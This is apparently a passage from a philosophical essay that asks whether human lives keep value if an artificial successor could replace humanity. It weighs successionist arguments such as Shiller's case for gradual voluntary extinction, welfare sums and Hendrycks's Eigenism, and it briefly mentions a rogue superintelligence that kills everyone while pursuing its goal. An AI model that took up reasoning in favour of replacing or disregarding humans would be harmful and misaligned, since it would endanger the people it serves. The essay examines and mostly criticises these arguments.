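For most individuals, though, it has already ended. The figure of 1,000 applies to humanity as a whole. One particular bus driver in Lima almost certainly makes no difference to whether anyone builds a superintelligence, since the work would go on without her. Someone who takes step 3 seriously has to say that her life doesn't matter even now, before the handover, and that the same is true of nearly everyone except a few engineers, their suppliers and perhaps others who support their work.

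The machine could owe people something for their past help only if they already mattered apart from that help, so a debt of gratitude couldn't give them a standing they didn't already have. A homeowner must still pay the builder after the house is finished but owes the cement mixer nothing, because only the builder matters apart from the job.

The example also assumes that the final value of 50 stays the same after the machine arrives. Moore's definition guarantees this for any value that depends solely on what people are like. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report that Jonathan Dancy disagrees, because he thinks changes elsewhere can affect how much value a thing's own features give it. Final value that depends on relations can change. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a rare stamp, whose value the post office could destroy by printing a few hundred million more.

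If human worth depended on our being the only conscious minds in the universe, making new ones would reduce it, just as printing more copies of a rare stamp lowers the stamp's value. This is a good reason not to base human worth on uniqueness. The value of a friendship doesn't depend on rarity, because two old friends lose nothing when other people make friends.

A critic could accept a final value of 50 but object that it is small. If the machine could turn the resources used to feed and house people into 60 units of value, the total would be higher without them. Whether it would be right to act on that calculation depends on whether beings with final value are replaceable, which is a separate question. But anyone making the calculation must at least count doing without people as a loss, which they wouldn't have to do if step 3 were true.

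### Who does the valuing?

The figure of 50 was arbitrary, and philosophers disagree about what could make any such figure correct. Langton explains the disagreement with her version of a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do the gods love a thing because it is good, or is it good because they love it? She compares two ways of saying "Out!" When an umpire says it, he is trying to report what happened on the field, and he can be wrong. When a boss says it to an employee, her saying so makes it true.

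Realists such as Moore think that a thing's goodness doesn't depend on whether anybody cares about it, so human beings could be mistaken about their own worth. They might have overrated themselves for thousands of years, and a superintelligence might be the first to notice. But a superintelligence could also be mistaken. If humans are valuable for their own sake, a machine that ignored them would be making a mistake, however clever it was.

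Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, argued against realism in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argues that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value, since ancestors who cared about their own survival and their own children left more descendants than those who didn't. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the independent truths about value they believe in. If the two are unrelated, our values could be correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. Realists could reply that evolution favoured people who could detect those truths, but a simpler explanation is that people came to value caring for their children because it helped the children survive, whether or not it is also correct.

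A realist who is also a successionist might use Street's argument against the belief that humans matter, since natural selection would have led people to think highly of human beings even if that belief were false. But natural selection also gave people their fondness for pleasure, knowledge and intelligence. If evolution discredits the belief that humans matter, it equally discredits the belief that a more intelligent and blissful successor would matter more. Many realists answer Street by saying that reason lets us correct what we inherited, as it does in mathematics, but successionists and their opponents can both give this answer.

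Street is a constructivist. She thinks that what is valuable for someone is whatever follows from that person's own values, given the facts. People can still be wrong on this view. Suppose a man says that humans are only a bootloader, but would give up his house, his career and the whole future of computing to save his daughter. By his own values, his daughter isn't only a means, so he is mistaken about what he believes. But Street denies that there is any value beyond the standpoints of valuers. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who enjoyed torturing people and valued nothing that conflicted with it, would not be making an error of reasoning. A superintelligence that cared nothing for people would be in the same position, so human life could be valuable to us and worthless to the machine without either of us being wrong.

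Korsgaard argued in her early work that people who act for reasons are committed to valuing one another. As Langton reports the argument, anyone who acts for reasons must regard her aims as good. She must therefore believe that she has the power to make things good by choosing them, and that everyone else who chooses has the same power and the same worth. The argument is about human beings, but if it works, it should also commit a machine that acts for reasons to valuing people. Langton doubts every step, though. A woman who thinks that relieving pain is good needn't think that she *made* it good by choosing it, and even if she did, she could think that she alone had this power.

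Korsgaard later came to think that people confer value even on themselves. Langton objects with the case of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who studied Kant's work and wrote to him in despair in 1791. Maria later told him she felt "superfluous, unnecessary" and that nothing attracted her any more. If people have worth only because they value themselves, Langton says, then Maria was right to think she had none. Langton finds this unbelievable and thinks Kant would have told Maria that her worth didn't depend on whether anyone, including Maria herself, valued it.

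The same objection applies to whole societies. If a society became convinced that it was only a bootloader, and stopped valuing itself for any other reason, the view that Langton attacks implies that it would be correct. It seems much more natural to say that the society had made a terrible mistake. This favours realism, though Street could reply that people who said they had stopped valuing themselves would very probably still flinch from pain and miss their friends, so they would be wrong by their own values too.

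A third possibility is that value depends on valuers but not on their opinions. Korsgaard (2025) argues in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, taken from a book manuscript, that everything good must be good *for* someone. Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, holds that the value of human beings is relational, not absolute, but still limits how we may treat them. On this kind of view, happiness could be good for Maria even while she didn't care about it, just as food is good for a patient who has lost his appetite. A successor "worth 1,000" would also have to be good for somebody, which a galaxy of unconscious machines might not be.

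That would make it a fact that human lives can go well or badly for the people who live them, and no machine could change this fact by having other priorities. It is harder to say whether the fact would give the machine a reason to care. A realist can hold that the reason exists even if the machine never recognises it. Street would say that whether the reason exists depends on what the machine already values.

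## Would a better successor make humans replaceable?

Someone could agree that human lives have final value and still think a better successor should take our place. The strongest argument for this treats people as containers. On this view, happiness or consciousness matters for its own sake, people matter because they hold some of it, and a container that held more would be better. Faggella's description of humanity as a torch for the flame of consciousness suggests such a view.

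### Cups and their contents

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer considered an old defence of eating meat. If nobody ate bacon, hardly any pigs would exist, so people who eat it give pigs the chance to live. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and replaces it with an equally contented one that otherwise wouldn't have hatched. If only total pleasure matters, the world has lost nothing. Singer thought this reasoning could apply to animals that aren't aware of themselves as having a future. He compared them to receptacles, which we can break without loss if we first pour their contents into others without spilling any.

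He didn't apply the argument to beings who know they have a future and want things from it. Killing them frustrates those wants, and satisfying a replacement's wants doesn't undo that. This group includes most humans but, on his account, not newborn babies, which is one reason the book caused an uproar.

Tom Regan, another philosopher who defended animals, rejected this view entirely. In his essay "The Case for Animal Rights" (1985), he compares individuals, as utilitarians see them, to cups that may hold sweet or bitter liquids. Only the liquid has value. He then imagines a rich, bad-tempered aunt whose nephew could arrange her death, inherit her money and give much of it to a children's hospital. If the good outweighed the harm, a utilitarian would apparently have to approve. Regan answers that the aunt has a value of her own, equal to anyone else's, however little pleasure her life contains.

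Utilitarians can object that happiness isn't like a liquid, because it can't exist without belonging to somebody. They may want the aunt to be happy for her own sake. They can also distinguish between outweighing a loss and making up for it. A mother in a flood who can save either two of her children or the third may save the two, but they don't replace the third, and she is right to grieve. Humans are replaceable only if the exchange loses nothing of value, so a successor could outweigh them without making them replaceable. This would be little comfort to the humans, but it would mean that they had never been merely containers for happiness.

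### The welfare sum

Suppose 8 billion people each have a welfare of 10, for a total of 80 billion. If the same resources could instead support 80 billion artificial minds, each with a welfare of 20, the total would be 1,600 billion, which is twenty times as much.

The figures are illustrative, but philosophers take the possibility seriously. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". Such claims could arise partly because people could mass-produce these minds. Four assumptions turn the sum into an argument for replacement.

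One assumption is that the outcome with more total welfare is better. Someone who cares about average welfare would reach the same verdict here, because the machines' average of 20 is higher than the humans' 10. The verdict changes if we count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. The machines' welfare then gives us no reason to create them. But on this view it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a child who would spend its whole life in agony, since that child, like the machines, would exist only if we decided to create it.

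Even if the better outcome is the one with more total welfare, that justifies replacing humans only if they compete with machines for resources. If both populations could exist, total welfare would be 1,680 billion, and getting rid of the humans would be a mistake because it would lower that total. In the example they do compete, because each person uses resources that could support ten machines. Keeping one person at a welfare of 10 therefore means giving up 200 units of machine welfare.

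The sum also assumes that we can compare welfare across kinds of mind. We judge how other people are doing partly from bodies and behaviour like our own, but a machine might describe bliss only because it had learned from people's descriptions of it. The comparison doesn't have to be exact, though. With ten machines for each person, the machines' total welfare is higher as long as each has more than a tenth of the average person's welfare. This makes the argument harder to escape but also less attractive, since it implies that 80 billion machines with barely tolerable lives would be better than 8 billion happy people. Derek Parfit called the general form of this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

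The last assumption is that the transition itself does little harm. Suppose the knowledge that humanity was ending reduced the last 8 billion people's welfare from 10 to 0 for their whole lives. That would be a one-time loss of 80 billion units, while the gain would be 1,520 billion in every later generation. A utilitarian who objects to replacement because of the last humans' misery would need to show that it would be far greater than this, or that the transition might fail altogether.

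### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the case without committing itself to a theory that adds up welfare. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits.
3. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who those generations are.
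4. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.
5. So, once we can create them, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller mostly assumes the first premise. He imagines creatures that fall in love and write novels full of self-doubt, and he thinks it reasonable to guess that we could make them by the end of this century.

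For the second, he points out that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so we age, want things we can't have and are cruel to one another. A designer could avoid all this. But a company designing machines might select them for how well they sell, and an army for how well they fight, rather than for a good life.

Shiller devotes most of his effort to the third premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from the widely shared belief that it would be wrong to damage the climate badly for our own profit. But a different climate policy would change who met whom and which children they had. The people who suffered from our policy would not have existed without it, so we couldn't say that it had made them worse off. Shiller concludes that the policy must be wrong because we would be choosing a less happy population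 over a happier one. If so, we have the same kind of reason to choose a very happy population over a fairly happy one. He adds that most policies with large effects on the future both help and harm it, so if only the harms counted, we would have to reject many policies that are good overall.

This is a good argument that benefits to future people matter, but the principle has strange results when we apply it to humans. Suppose an island's people are gloomier than their neighbours for genetic reasons, and medicine can't help. The principle gives them a reason to stop having children and leave the island to the neighbours' descendants. Shiller might accept this, since he compares his argument with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's claim that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. But the parents Savulescu describes still have a child of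 their own. Shiller treats the two cases as alike by calling the machines our "progeny", which returns to Moravec's idea that machines can be our children.

Shiller defends the fourth premise against people who would rather improve humans than replace them. He argues that starting from scratch will probably be easier, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and land. To those who say that imperfection gives life depth, he replies that we could build machines that have gambling problems or usually fail at love, if that really made their lives better. To those who value humans for the sake of diversity, he says that machines could vary much more than we do, and that we could keep "a token number" of people in small communities.

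Shiller rules out extinction by force or suicide. Humans could instead die out gradually, with each generation much smaller than the one before, and the last of them would have their artificial successors for company. He claims this would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but leaves open whether we have an obligation to do it.

Shiller also allows sceptics to treat the conclusion as a sign that an assumption is false. Perhaps nobody can create artificial minds or know that they have, perhaps we owe future generations very little, or perhaps something about human value is hard to replace. The last possibility seems the most promising. He considers whether machines would lack something valuable because they aren't natural, and fairly dismisses this as ad hoc. But he looks mainly for a valuable feature that a machine couldn't have, and people may value humanity for more than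 its features.

### Cohen and the value of what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a conservative attitude to valuable things, a bias in favour of keeping what has value even when we could replace it with something of greater value. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not just for the amount of value in it. He also considers, more briefly, the idea that we must accept some things as given.

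Suppose a council offers to replace a town's old library with a slightly better one. A resident could agree that the new library would be better and still object, because she thinks that a good library's already existing is a reason to keep it. If she is right, we shouldn't always choose the option with the greatest total value.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by how good their results are, can try to include her objection in the sum. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many of Cohen's cases make sense if a thing's history can give it final value, as Lincoln's pen may have. The old library would then be worth more than the council thought. But humanity's history would likewise only raise the figure of 80 billion, and a good enough successor could still exceed it. Cohen's bias adds something new only if it is still a reason to keep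 a thing after we have counted all its value.

*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) bases that reason on human psychology. We become attached to valuable things in our lives, and losing them hurts. This is plausible, but it is a weak defence of humanity. If the reason depends on attachment, people attached to machines would have the same kind of reason to keep them, and the reason to keep humanity would weaken as fewer people cared about it.

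Shiller's plan also wouldn't replace any living person, because everyone would live out their life. So Cohen's bias counts against the plan only if humanity itself is one of the valuable things that exist, as a choir is something more than its present singers. This seems plausible, but the bias might then also count against changing humans very much. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, ask whether it raises a new challenge to technologies that enhance people. Someone who wanted to preserve humanity by uploading everyone would have to show that the uploads were still humanity.

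According to a review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the bias toward existing value isn't absolute. That is a serious limit when the successor offers twenty times as much value. Even if we counted existing value five times over, humanity's 80 billion would become only 400 billion, far short of the successor's 1,600 billion.

It might help if the machines had room elsewhere. Suppose they could use a thousand planets like Earth, for a total of 1,600,000 billion. If they left one planet to humans, the total would be 1,598,480 billion, about 0.1% less. Someone willing to give up a small *share* of the possible value to avoid destroying something good would leave humans their planet. But if the bias only multiplies the value of what exists, the extra planets change nothing, because the choice for the last planet is still between 400 billion and 1,600 billion.

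### Rights against the exchange

Regan held that the aunt's value gives her rights, and a right isn't just another quantity to add to the sum. If she has a right to live, her nephew may not kill her, even if the hospital badly needs the money. The same right forbids anyone to kill 8 billion people to make room for 80 billion happier machines. The machines have no competing right to be created, because they don't yet exist to hold one.

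This argument works well against a violent takeover, at least for people who believe in such rights. It works less well against Shiller, because his plan doesn't kill anyone. An unconceived child has no more rights than an unbuilt machine, so the point that ruled out the machines' claims also rules out those of future humans.

Shiller grants that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final choice to individuals. If so, voluntary replacement would probably shrink humanity rather than end it. Even if 99% of people agreed to have no children, the other 1%, about 80 million people, could go on raising families. To end humanity, someone would have to stop them, and Shiller rules out force.

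But people can lose their future without anyone using force against them. If land and energy went to whoever used them most efficiently, a couple might be free to have children but unable to afford a home. A defender of rights would need to show that people have a right to some share of resources, which is much more controversial than a right not to be killed.

### Preferring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery, who opposes successionism, concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value on which only biological humans count. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists ask us to accept much the same thing for humanity.

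She doesn't claim that her preference is objectively right, and she thinks it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. But she expects most people to want their descendants to exist, so they have a common interest in protecting everyone's freedom to be partial. Her view is close to Williams's loyalty to the human side, although she starts with the family.

Panickssery doesn't want humans to stay as they are for ever. She can accept a very gradual change, like the one from apes to us, in which each generation comes from the last and welcomes the next. She contrasts this with a story about chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas' world might be excellent, but the chimps would have no descendants in it. She also says she values her children whether or not they produce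 grandchildren, so no generation in the gradual change is only a step towards a later one.

One objection is that being natural doesn't justify a preference, since evolution also gave us an urge to hurt our rivals, which we are right to resist. That is true, but a mother can prefer her own baby to a cleverer one without hurting anybody. The objection would be stronger if sentient machines already existed and we could keep humanity going only by destroying them. Partiality would then have to justify a serious harm, which is much harder than justifying a refusal to create a rival.

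Another objection is that some people feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to future machines. Panickssery's argument can't give these people a reason to want human descendants, though it can still give them a reason not to decide for everybody else.

### Would the successor feel anything?

If the machines had no experiences, many people would say that their welfare was 0 rather than 20, and the comparison would then be between 80 billion and 0.

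Doubt about this doesn't defeat the argument by itself. If there were a 10% chance that the machines had a welfare of 20 and a 90% chance that they felt nothing, their expected total would be 160 billion, twice humanity's. It would be lower than humanity's only if the chance were below 5%. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the machines would be conscious and miserable, which could be far worse than feeling nothing.

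There is a better case for waiting, because nobody could easily undo human extinction, while waiting a century would sacrifice little of the future and might teach us a lot about consciousness. But this is only a reason to delay. Shiller observes that sceptics who rely on doubts about artificial minds do not address the moral question, and that their position is precarious because better knowledge might remove those doubts. Anyone who would still object to replacement by machines that were certainly conscious has another reason and should explain it.

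### An heir of last resort

An artificial successor could also be a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" and that we should try to prevent their extinction. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if nothing outside the Earth has value, life here matters on a cosmic scale. But they think we should consider building successors if climate change or an incurable virus were slowly making extinction unavoidable.

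The heirs would be humanoid robots that learned to imitate particular people, as a robot learns to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. There probably wouldn't be enough robots to copy everyone. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting a machine-learning system choose whom to copy and which traits to pass on, because they doubt that people could agree in time. But people would first have to agree on what the system should look for, which would raise many of the same disagreements.

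Lavazza and Vilaça call human value absolute, yet they plan to hand it on to robots. They base that value on being sentient, conscious and rational, and a machine might one day be all three. This may seem to make humans replaceable, but Lavazza and Vilaça propose the handover only for when people can no longer be saved. Like making a will, planning for that case doesn't express a wish for it to happen.

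They think even robot heirs without feelings would preserve part of what matters. The robots could behave well towards one another, and might restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution back to something like us. Restarting life looks like ordinary instrumental value, since its value depends on sentient beings eventually appearing.

A published commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls the plan an insurance policy. It says the money might be better spent on preventing extinction, but accepts that ignoring the worst case may be irresponsible. It is more critical of Lavazza and Vilaça's suggestion that a superintelligence that killed everyone might itself be a "super-successor", since humans made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had some good descendants. The commentary answers that in the usual scenarios, a dangerous superintelligence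 is an unconscious tool that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, perhaps by giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. We have little reason to expect such a machine to have the good qualities of an heir.

Lavazza and Vilaça also hope that a network of artificial heirs could stop a rogue superintelligence. The commentary replies that machines that could stop one should also be able to save humans.

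The commentary also argues that heirs without experiences would probably not be worth much. Few of us, it suggests, would choose extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who played the piano brilliantly. Its other example is a world where machines like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, make endless progress in science and culture with nobody aware of it. The commentary concludes that Lavazza and Vilaça have really given us a reason to develop conscious AI. That would make the insurance more valuable, but it would also supply what Shiller's argument requires, because if an heir is good enough to be worth having after a disaster, someone will ask why we should wait for one.

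### Counting copies for less

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to build resistance to replacement into the arithmetic. "Eigen" is German for "own". On this view, a person or a community should give more weight to those who carry more of its own pattern, meaning its memories, relationships, values and habits:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i, and c(i) is how closely i is connected to the pattern. Egoists set c at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else. Utilitarians set it at 1 for everyone, so they should be willing to be replaced by anyone slightly happier. Hendrycks wants a view between these two.

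To measure connectedness, he borrows a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing the credit for a joint result. Each contributor gets credit for what they add to what the others already provide. If the pieces of a pattern are independent of one another, everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of the credit for it, and c(i) is i's total credit divided by the size of the whole pattern.

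Suppose Ana and Ben are a community whose pattern has ten pieces of equal size. Both know four of them, Ana alone knows three, and Ben alone knows the other three. Each gets full credit for three pieces and half the credit for four, so each has a connectedness of (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Then eight identical machines join the community, knowing only the four pieces that Ana and Ben both know. Ten individuals now split the credit for those pieces, so each machine has a connectedness of 0.04, and Ana and Ben fall to 0.34 each.

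| Who exists | Total welfare | Hendrycks's measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben, at 10 each | 20 | 10 |
| Ana, Ben and eight machines at 1 each | 28 | 7.1 |
| Ana, Ben and eight machines at 20 each | 180 | 13.2 |
| Eight machines at 20 each, without Ana and Ben | 160 | 8 |
| A million machines at 20 each, without Ana and Ben | 20 million | 8 |

A utilitarian would exchange Ana and Ben for the machines, but on Hendrycks's measure the exchange lowers the value from 10 to 8, and adding more copies doesn't raise it. He uses the same reasoning against a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which a hundred trillion barely contented AIs replace a billion flourishing people.

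His proof that newcomers reduce the value assumes that they are worse off than the people already there, as in the table's second row. The machines in the welfare sum are better off, and in the third row their arrival raises the value. Ana and Ben are not replaceable there only because they know things the machines don't. They become replaceable if the machines' welfare is above 25, because four tenths of the pattern at that welfare is worth more than 10. They also become replaceable if machines with a welfare of 20 carry more than half the pattern, and machines trained on most of what people have written might carry a great deal of it.

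The discount for copies also has an ugly consequence. If a thousand identical minds are in pain, each gets a thousandth of the weight, so their suffering counts no more than one mind's. Hendrycks says the discount isn't essential to his theory and that there may be better ways to measure connectedness. But without it, large numbers of similar machines could count for much more, and the protection would be weaker.

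The measure also depends on whose pattern we start from. Hendrycks says that a mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the city's parks to power a machine that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than ours, because her job is to look after Chicago. This is a numerical version of Panickssery's partiality. A community of machines using the same formula would start from its own pattern, in which humans might count for very little. Hendrycks hopes to prevent this by giving AIs long private histories with particular people, so that an AI that lost its companion would lose part of itself. This could protect someone who had never had such a companion only if she mattered to someone who did.

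## Can serving another's purpose give a life meaning?

Nuns, soldiers and revolutionaries have found meaning in serving a cause larger than themselves. A successionist could say that making a superintelligence is the largest cause of all, and someone who thought she had taken part in something great might not mind being replaced. But a person can serve a larger purpose and get no meaning from it, as two well-known thought experiments about humans who exist to be eaten illustrate.

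### Humans as food

In *The Absurd*, Nagel (1971) imagines that other creatures are raising us for food, and even that the human race was bred for this. He gives two reasons why this purpose wouldn't make our lives meaningful. We wouldn't know whether the creatures' own lives had any significance. And although our role as food might make our lives meaningful to them, it isn't clear how it would make our lives meaningful to us.

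Nagel admits that service to a higher being isn't usually like this. Believers expect to see and share in God's glory, whereas chickens "do not share in the glory of coq au vin". Members of a revolution can also come to feel that it is part of them. So a role can give someone meaning only if the larger enterprise matters in terms she can understand and share.

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagines that humanity's cosmic role is to be food for travellers passing between galaxies. He adds that the travellers are important, which removes Nagel's first doubt, but he expects that we still wouldn't be satisfied. Nozick thinks a role should draw on qualities we prize in ourselves, in a way that fits our reasons for prizing them. Being food doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody is proud of tasting good. He also doubts that we would be content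 with a trivial part in God's plan, such as fixing a leaky tap.

The food cases have so many faults that it is hard to tell which one matters. If the travellers asked permission first and waited until each person had died of old age, the arrangement would be like leaving one's body to a medical school. A woman could be glad to do this, and it might add a little meaning to her death, but she wouldn't conclude that this was the purpose of her life. The killing and the lack of consent explain why the original role is horrible, but Nozick's condition is needed to explain why even the kinder version would mean so little.

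### Baier's servant and Sartre's paper-knife

Kurt Baier objected to assigned purposes in a 1957 essay, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* credits with prompting a great deal of philosophical writing on the subject. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, quotes the key passage. Baier says that we don't disparage a dog by saying it has no purpose, but we would insult a man in livery at a garden party by asking him, "What is your purpose?" We would be treating him as a gadget, a domestic animal or a slave, whose own aims count for little. Baier thinks religion insults everyone in this way by regarding people as artefacts from God's laboratory.

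Believers often reply that God's purpose includes people's own good. Metz points out that this doesn't answer Baier, whose objection is that the purpose degrades people, not that it harms them. A guest who ordered a servant to take a walk for the good of the servant's heart would still be insulting him, and would be paternalistic as well.

In his 1945 lecture "Existentialism Is a Humanism", the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre compared God to a craftsman. A craftsman who makes a paper-knife knows beforehand what it is for, and a God who made humans would likewise have known their purpose. Sartre didn't believe in God, so he concluded that people exist first and decide afterwards what to be. He claimed that only his theory was "compatible with the dignity of man", because all others turned people into objects.

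But a maker's purpose determines much less about a person than about a knife. A girl whose parents had her so that the family bakery would have an heir can still become a dentist. Sartre himself said that God's existence would make no difference, since people would still have to choose. *A Meaningful life* mentions the same argument, that an objective purpose would be no use in itself because we would have to choose to accept it. The paper-knife is therefore a good argument against letting a maker's purpose decide how we live, but a weaker one against the idea that anyone has such a purpose for us.

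### A purpose that God requests

Metz uses *purpose theory* for the view that a life is meaningful insofar as it fulfils a purpose God has assigned. On this view, a person must carry out the purpose, not just be assigned it, and most supporters say she must do so freely. Metz asks whether a perfectly good God could assign a purpose without treating people disrespectfully, and he considers four ways God might assign one.

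God might threaten to punish people who don't serve his purpose. Metz says a state that punishes criminals because they deserve it also threatens everyone else, but only incidentally, and he doesn't find this disrespectful. He thinks purpose theorists should give up the idea of eternal hell, though, because nothing anyone does in a finite life could deserve infinite punishment.

God might also exploit people by making an offer they can't refuse, as someone would by offering a starving woman food in return for a kidney. Metz doubts that it would be exploitative to offer her food for working part-time in a soup kitchen, so he thinks God could offer heaven in return for acting morally. This is less convincing, because a rich man who could easily feed her would seem mean if he insisted on the work. Metz's safer suggestion is that God could offer a moderate reward or none.

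Baier himself worried that giving people a purpose would be condescending. Metz replies that God could ask them to adopt it. A moral choice is valuable only if someone makes it freely, so God can't simply order it. Metz compares God to a father who tells his adult daughter that he brought her up so that there would be another good person on the planet, and that he hopes she will share this aim. The father isn't insulting her, and it probably helps that he would go on loving her if she refused.

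The last worry is that the reason for creating someone may itself be disrespectful. Metz gives the example of a couple who have a child because they want a musician in the family, even if they never push her towards the piano. But he thinks a creator who made someone to be moral need not be treating her merely as a means. The difference may be that everyone has reason to be moral, whatever else they want, while a child may have no reason to care about music. Building superintelligence would be more like music than morality in this respect, since a person may have no reason to care about it.

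Metz also offers a reason why an all-powerful God would need anybody's help. Not even God can make someone freely choose to be good, because the choice wouldn't then be free. God would therefore always need people for this, whereas a superintelligence would need them only until it could run and repair itself.

Metz ends up doubting purpose theory for a different reason. If only God can make life meaningful, it must be because of a quality that only God has, such as existing outside time and never changing. But it is hard to see how a being outside time could have purposes. A superintelligence would exist in time and could have purposes, but it couldn't be the *only* source of meaning, because it would just have more of the knowledge and power that people already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) adds that Albert Einstein, Nelson Mandela and Pablo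 Picasso seem to have had meaningful lives even if there is no God. A superintelligence could therefore at most add to the meaning that people can find without it.

### Four conditions

The food cases and Metz's replies suggest that an assigned purpose could give a person's life meaning only if the end is good, she can understand it, she can accept or refuse it, and nobody may sacrifice her for it.

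The third condition doesn't imply that people without a choice have meaningless lives. Laird (2001) writes that the labour of slaves made the master's purposes intelligible but not their own. She also quotes Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery, as saying that many people would have taken the slaves' songs for jargon, but that they were "full of meaning" to the singers. Their lives had meaning that didn't come from the purpose the master had imposed.

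The fourth condition rules out sacrificing someone who hasn't agreed to it, so it doesn't imply that a firefighter who chose the risk and died rescuing a child had a less meaningful life. But agreeing to do the work isn't the same as agreeing to be sacrificed. A sailor who signs on for a voyage hasn't agreed to let the captain throw him overboard when they reach port.

| Case | Is the end good? | Can the person understand it? | Can the person refuse? | Does anyone sacrifice the person? |
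| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans raised as food | For the eaters, at least | They know what it is, but not why the eaters matter | No | Yes |
| A cathedral builder | Yes, if worship and beauty are good | Yes | Usually, by finding other work | No, though the work is dangerous |
| A parent | Yes | Yes | Often beforehand, hardly afterwards | Not usually |
| A believer serving God | Yes, if God is good | Partly | Yes, if God asks without threats | No, if God's purpose includes her good |
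| Humanity making a superintelligence | Nobody knows yet | The building of it, but perhaps not what it will do | A few companies and governments can; most people can't | Nobody knows yet |

A purpose can give meaning to people who never enjoy the result. A cathedral builder may die a century before the cathedral has a roof, and people working on AI may not live to benefit from their work either. But the builder knows what a cathedral is for, and he can imagine his great-grandchildren praying in it. Parents often have the role before they have chosen it, because a pregnancy was unplanned or their family expected it. They can still make the purpose their own, and they serve the good of someone they know.

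Humanity's case differs from the others in the table because nobody assigned the task, unless the people who want a superintelligence are now assigning it to everyone else. It does better than the food case on Nozick's test because making a mind draws on curiosity and skill, which people value. But for two of the four conditions, nobody can yet say whether it passes.

### Davis's three demands

Ginevra Davis argues in an Arena essay that humans exist to make a superintelligence, and she thinks this purpose can give life meaning. She accepts that a purpose alone isn't enough, citing Nozick's food case, and says that people want a meaning of life to meet three further conditions. It should be on a cosmic scale, explaining how humanity fits into everything there is. It should be personally relevant, which for her includes making daily life seem worthwhile, giving concrete advice about how to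 spend it, and comforting people in bad times. And it should be good, so that people are on the right side of history.

She thinks only religions have met all three demands. A believer who prays at the right times and eats the right foods adds a small weight to the right side of a cosmic balance. Most secular answers fail at least one, since personal relationships are too small and "fighting entropy" is too abstract to comfort anybody. She claims that making a superintelligence meets all three without anything supernatural.

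It does seem to meet the first. A machine that spread through the galaxy would act on a cosmic scale, and Metz agrees that a plan with an enormous range doesn't require God. He imagines people carrying one out by travelling at nearly the speed of light, as in *Star Trek*. But the scale would belong mostly to the machine's later actions. Someone who sells a climber boots contributes to an ascent of Everest without climbing it.

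Davis's argument for the second demand is more original. Developers train AI models on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from novels, textbooks, ancient scriptures and casual posts. A superintelligence built this way would contain small impressions of nearly everyone who has ever posted online, and of many writers who died long ago. Davis calls it a "silicon man", a synthesis of recorded human thought.

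The impressions would be very small. If a model learned from ten trillion tokens and one person had posted a million of them, about eight or nine novels' worth, that person's share would be one ten-millionth. A small share can still matter, as a vote does. The bigger problem is that people who never post anything have no share. Davis also admits that her argument depends on training methods not changing too much.

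Contributing text to a superintelligence also doesn't give people what Davis wants from a meaning, which is guidance on how to live. Religious stories give that guidance, and in them it matters whether people live well. But a model can learn from a cruel post as easily as from a kind one. If the point of daily life were to contribute text, a father at his sick daughter's bedside would do better to spend the time typing. Davis wouldn't advise this, but then she needs another reason why he is right to put the phone away, and that reason would presumably have nothing to do with superintelligence.

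### The wager on a good successor

To meet the third demand, the superintelligence has to be good. Davis describes making a superintelligence as humanity's greatest act of trust, and as a bet that civilization has always had a point. She reasons that if something really matters, it must be part of the universe and not just of human psychology, so a much greater mind should be able to find it. If nothing matters, even a machine that destroyed everything would do no harm.

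This resembles Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God. The table shows the stakes, again using invented figures, with a good successor worth 1,000 and human life worth 50. It assumes that a bad successor leaves no humans alive.

| | Good successor | Worthless successor | Successor that creates great misery | Nobody builds one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something matters | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 50 |
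| Nothing matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

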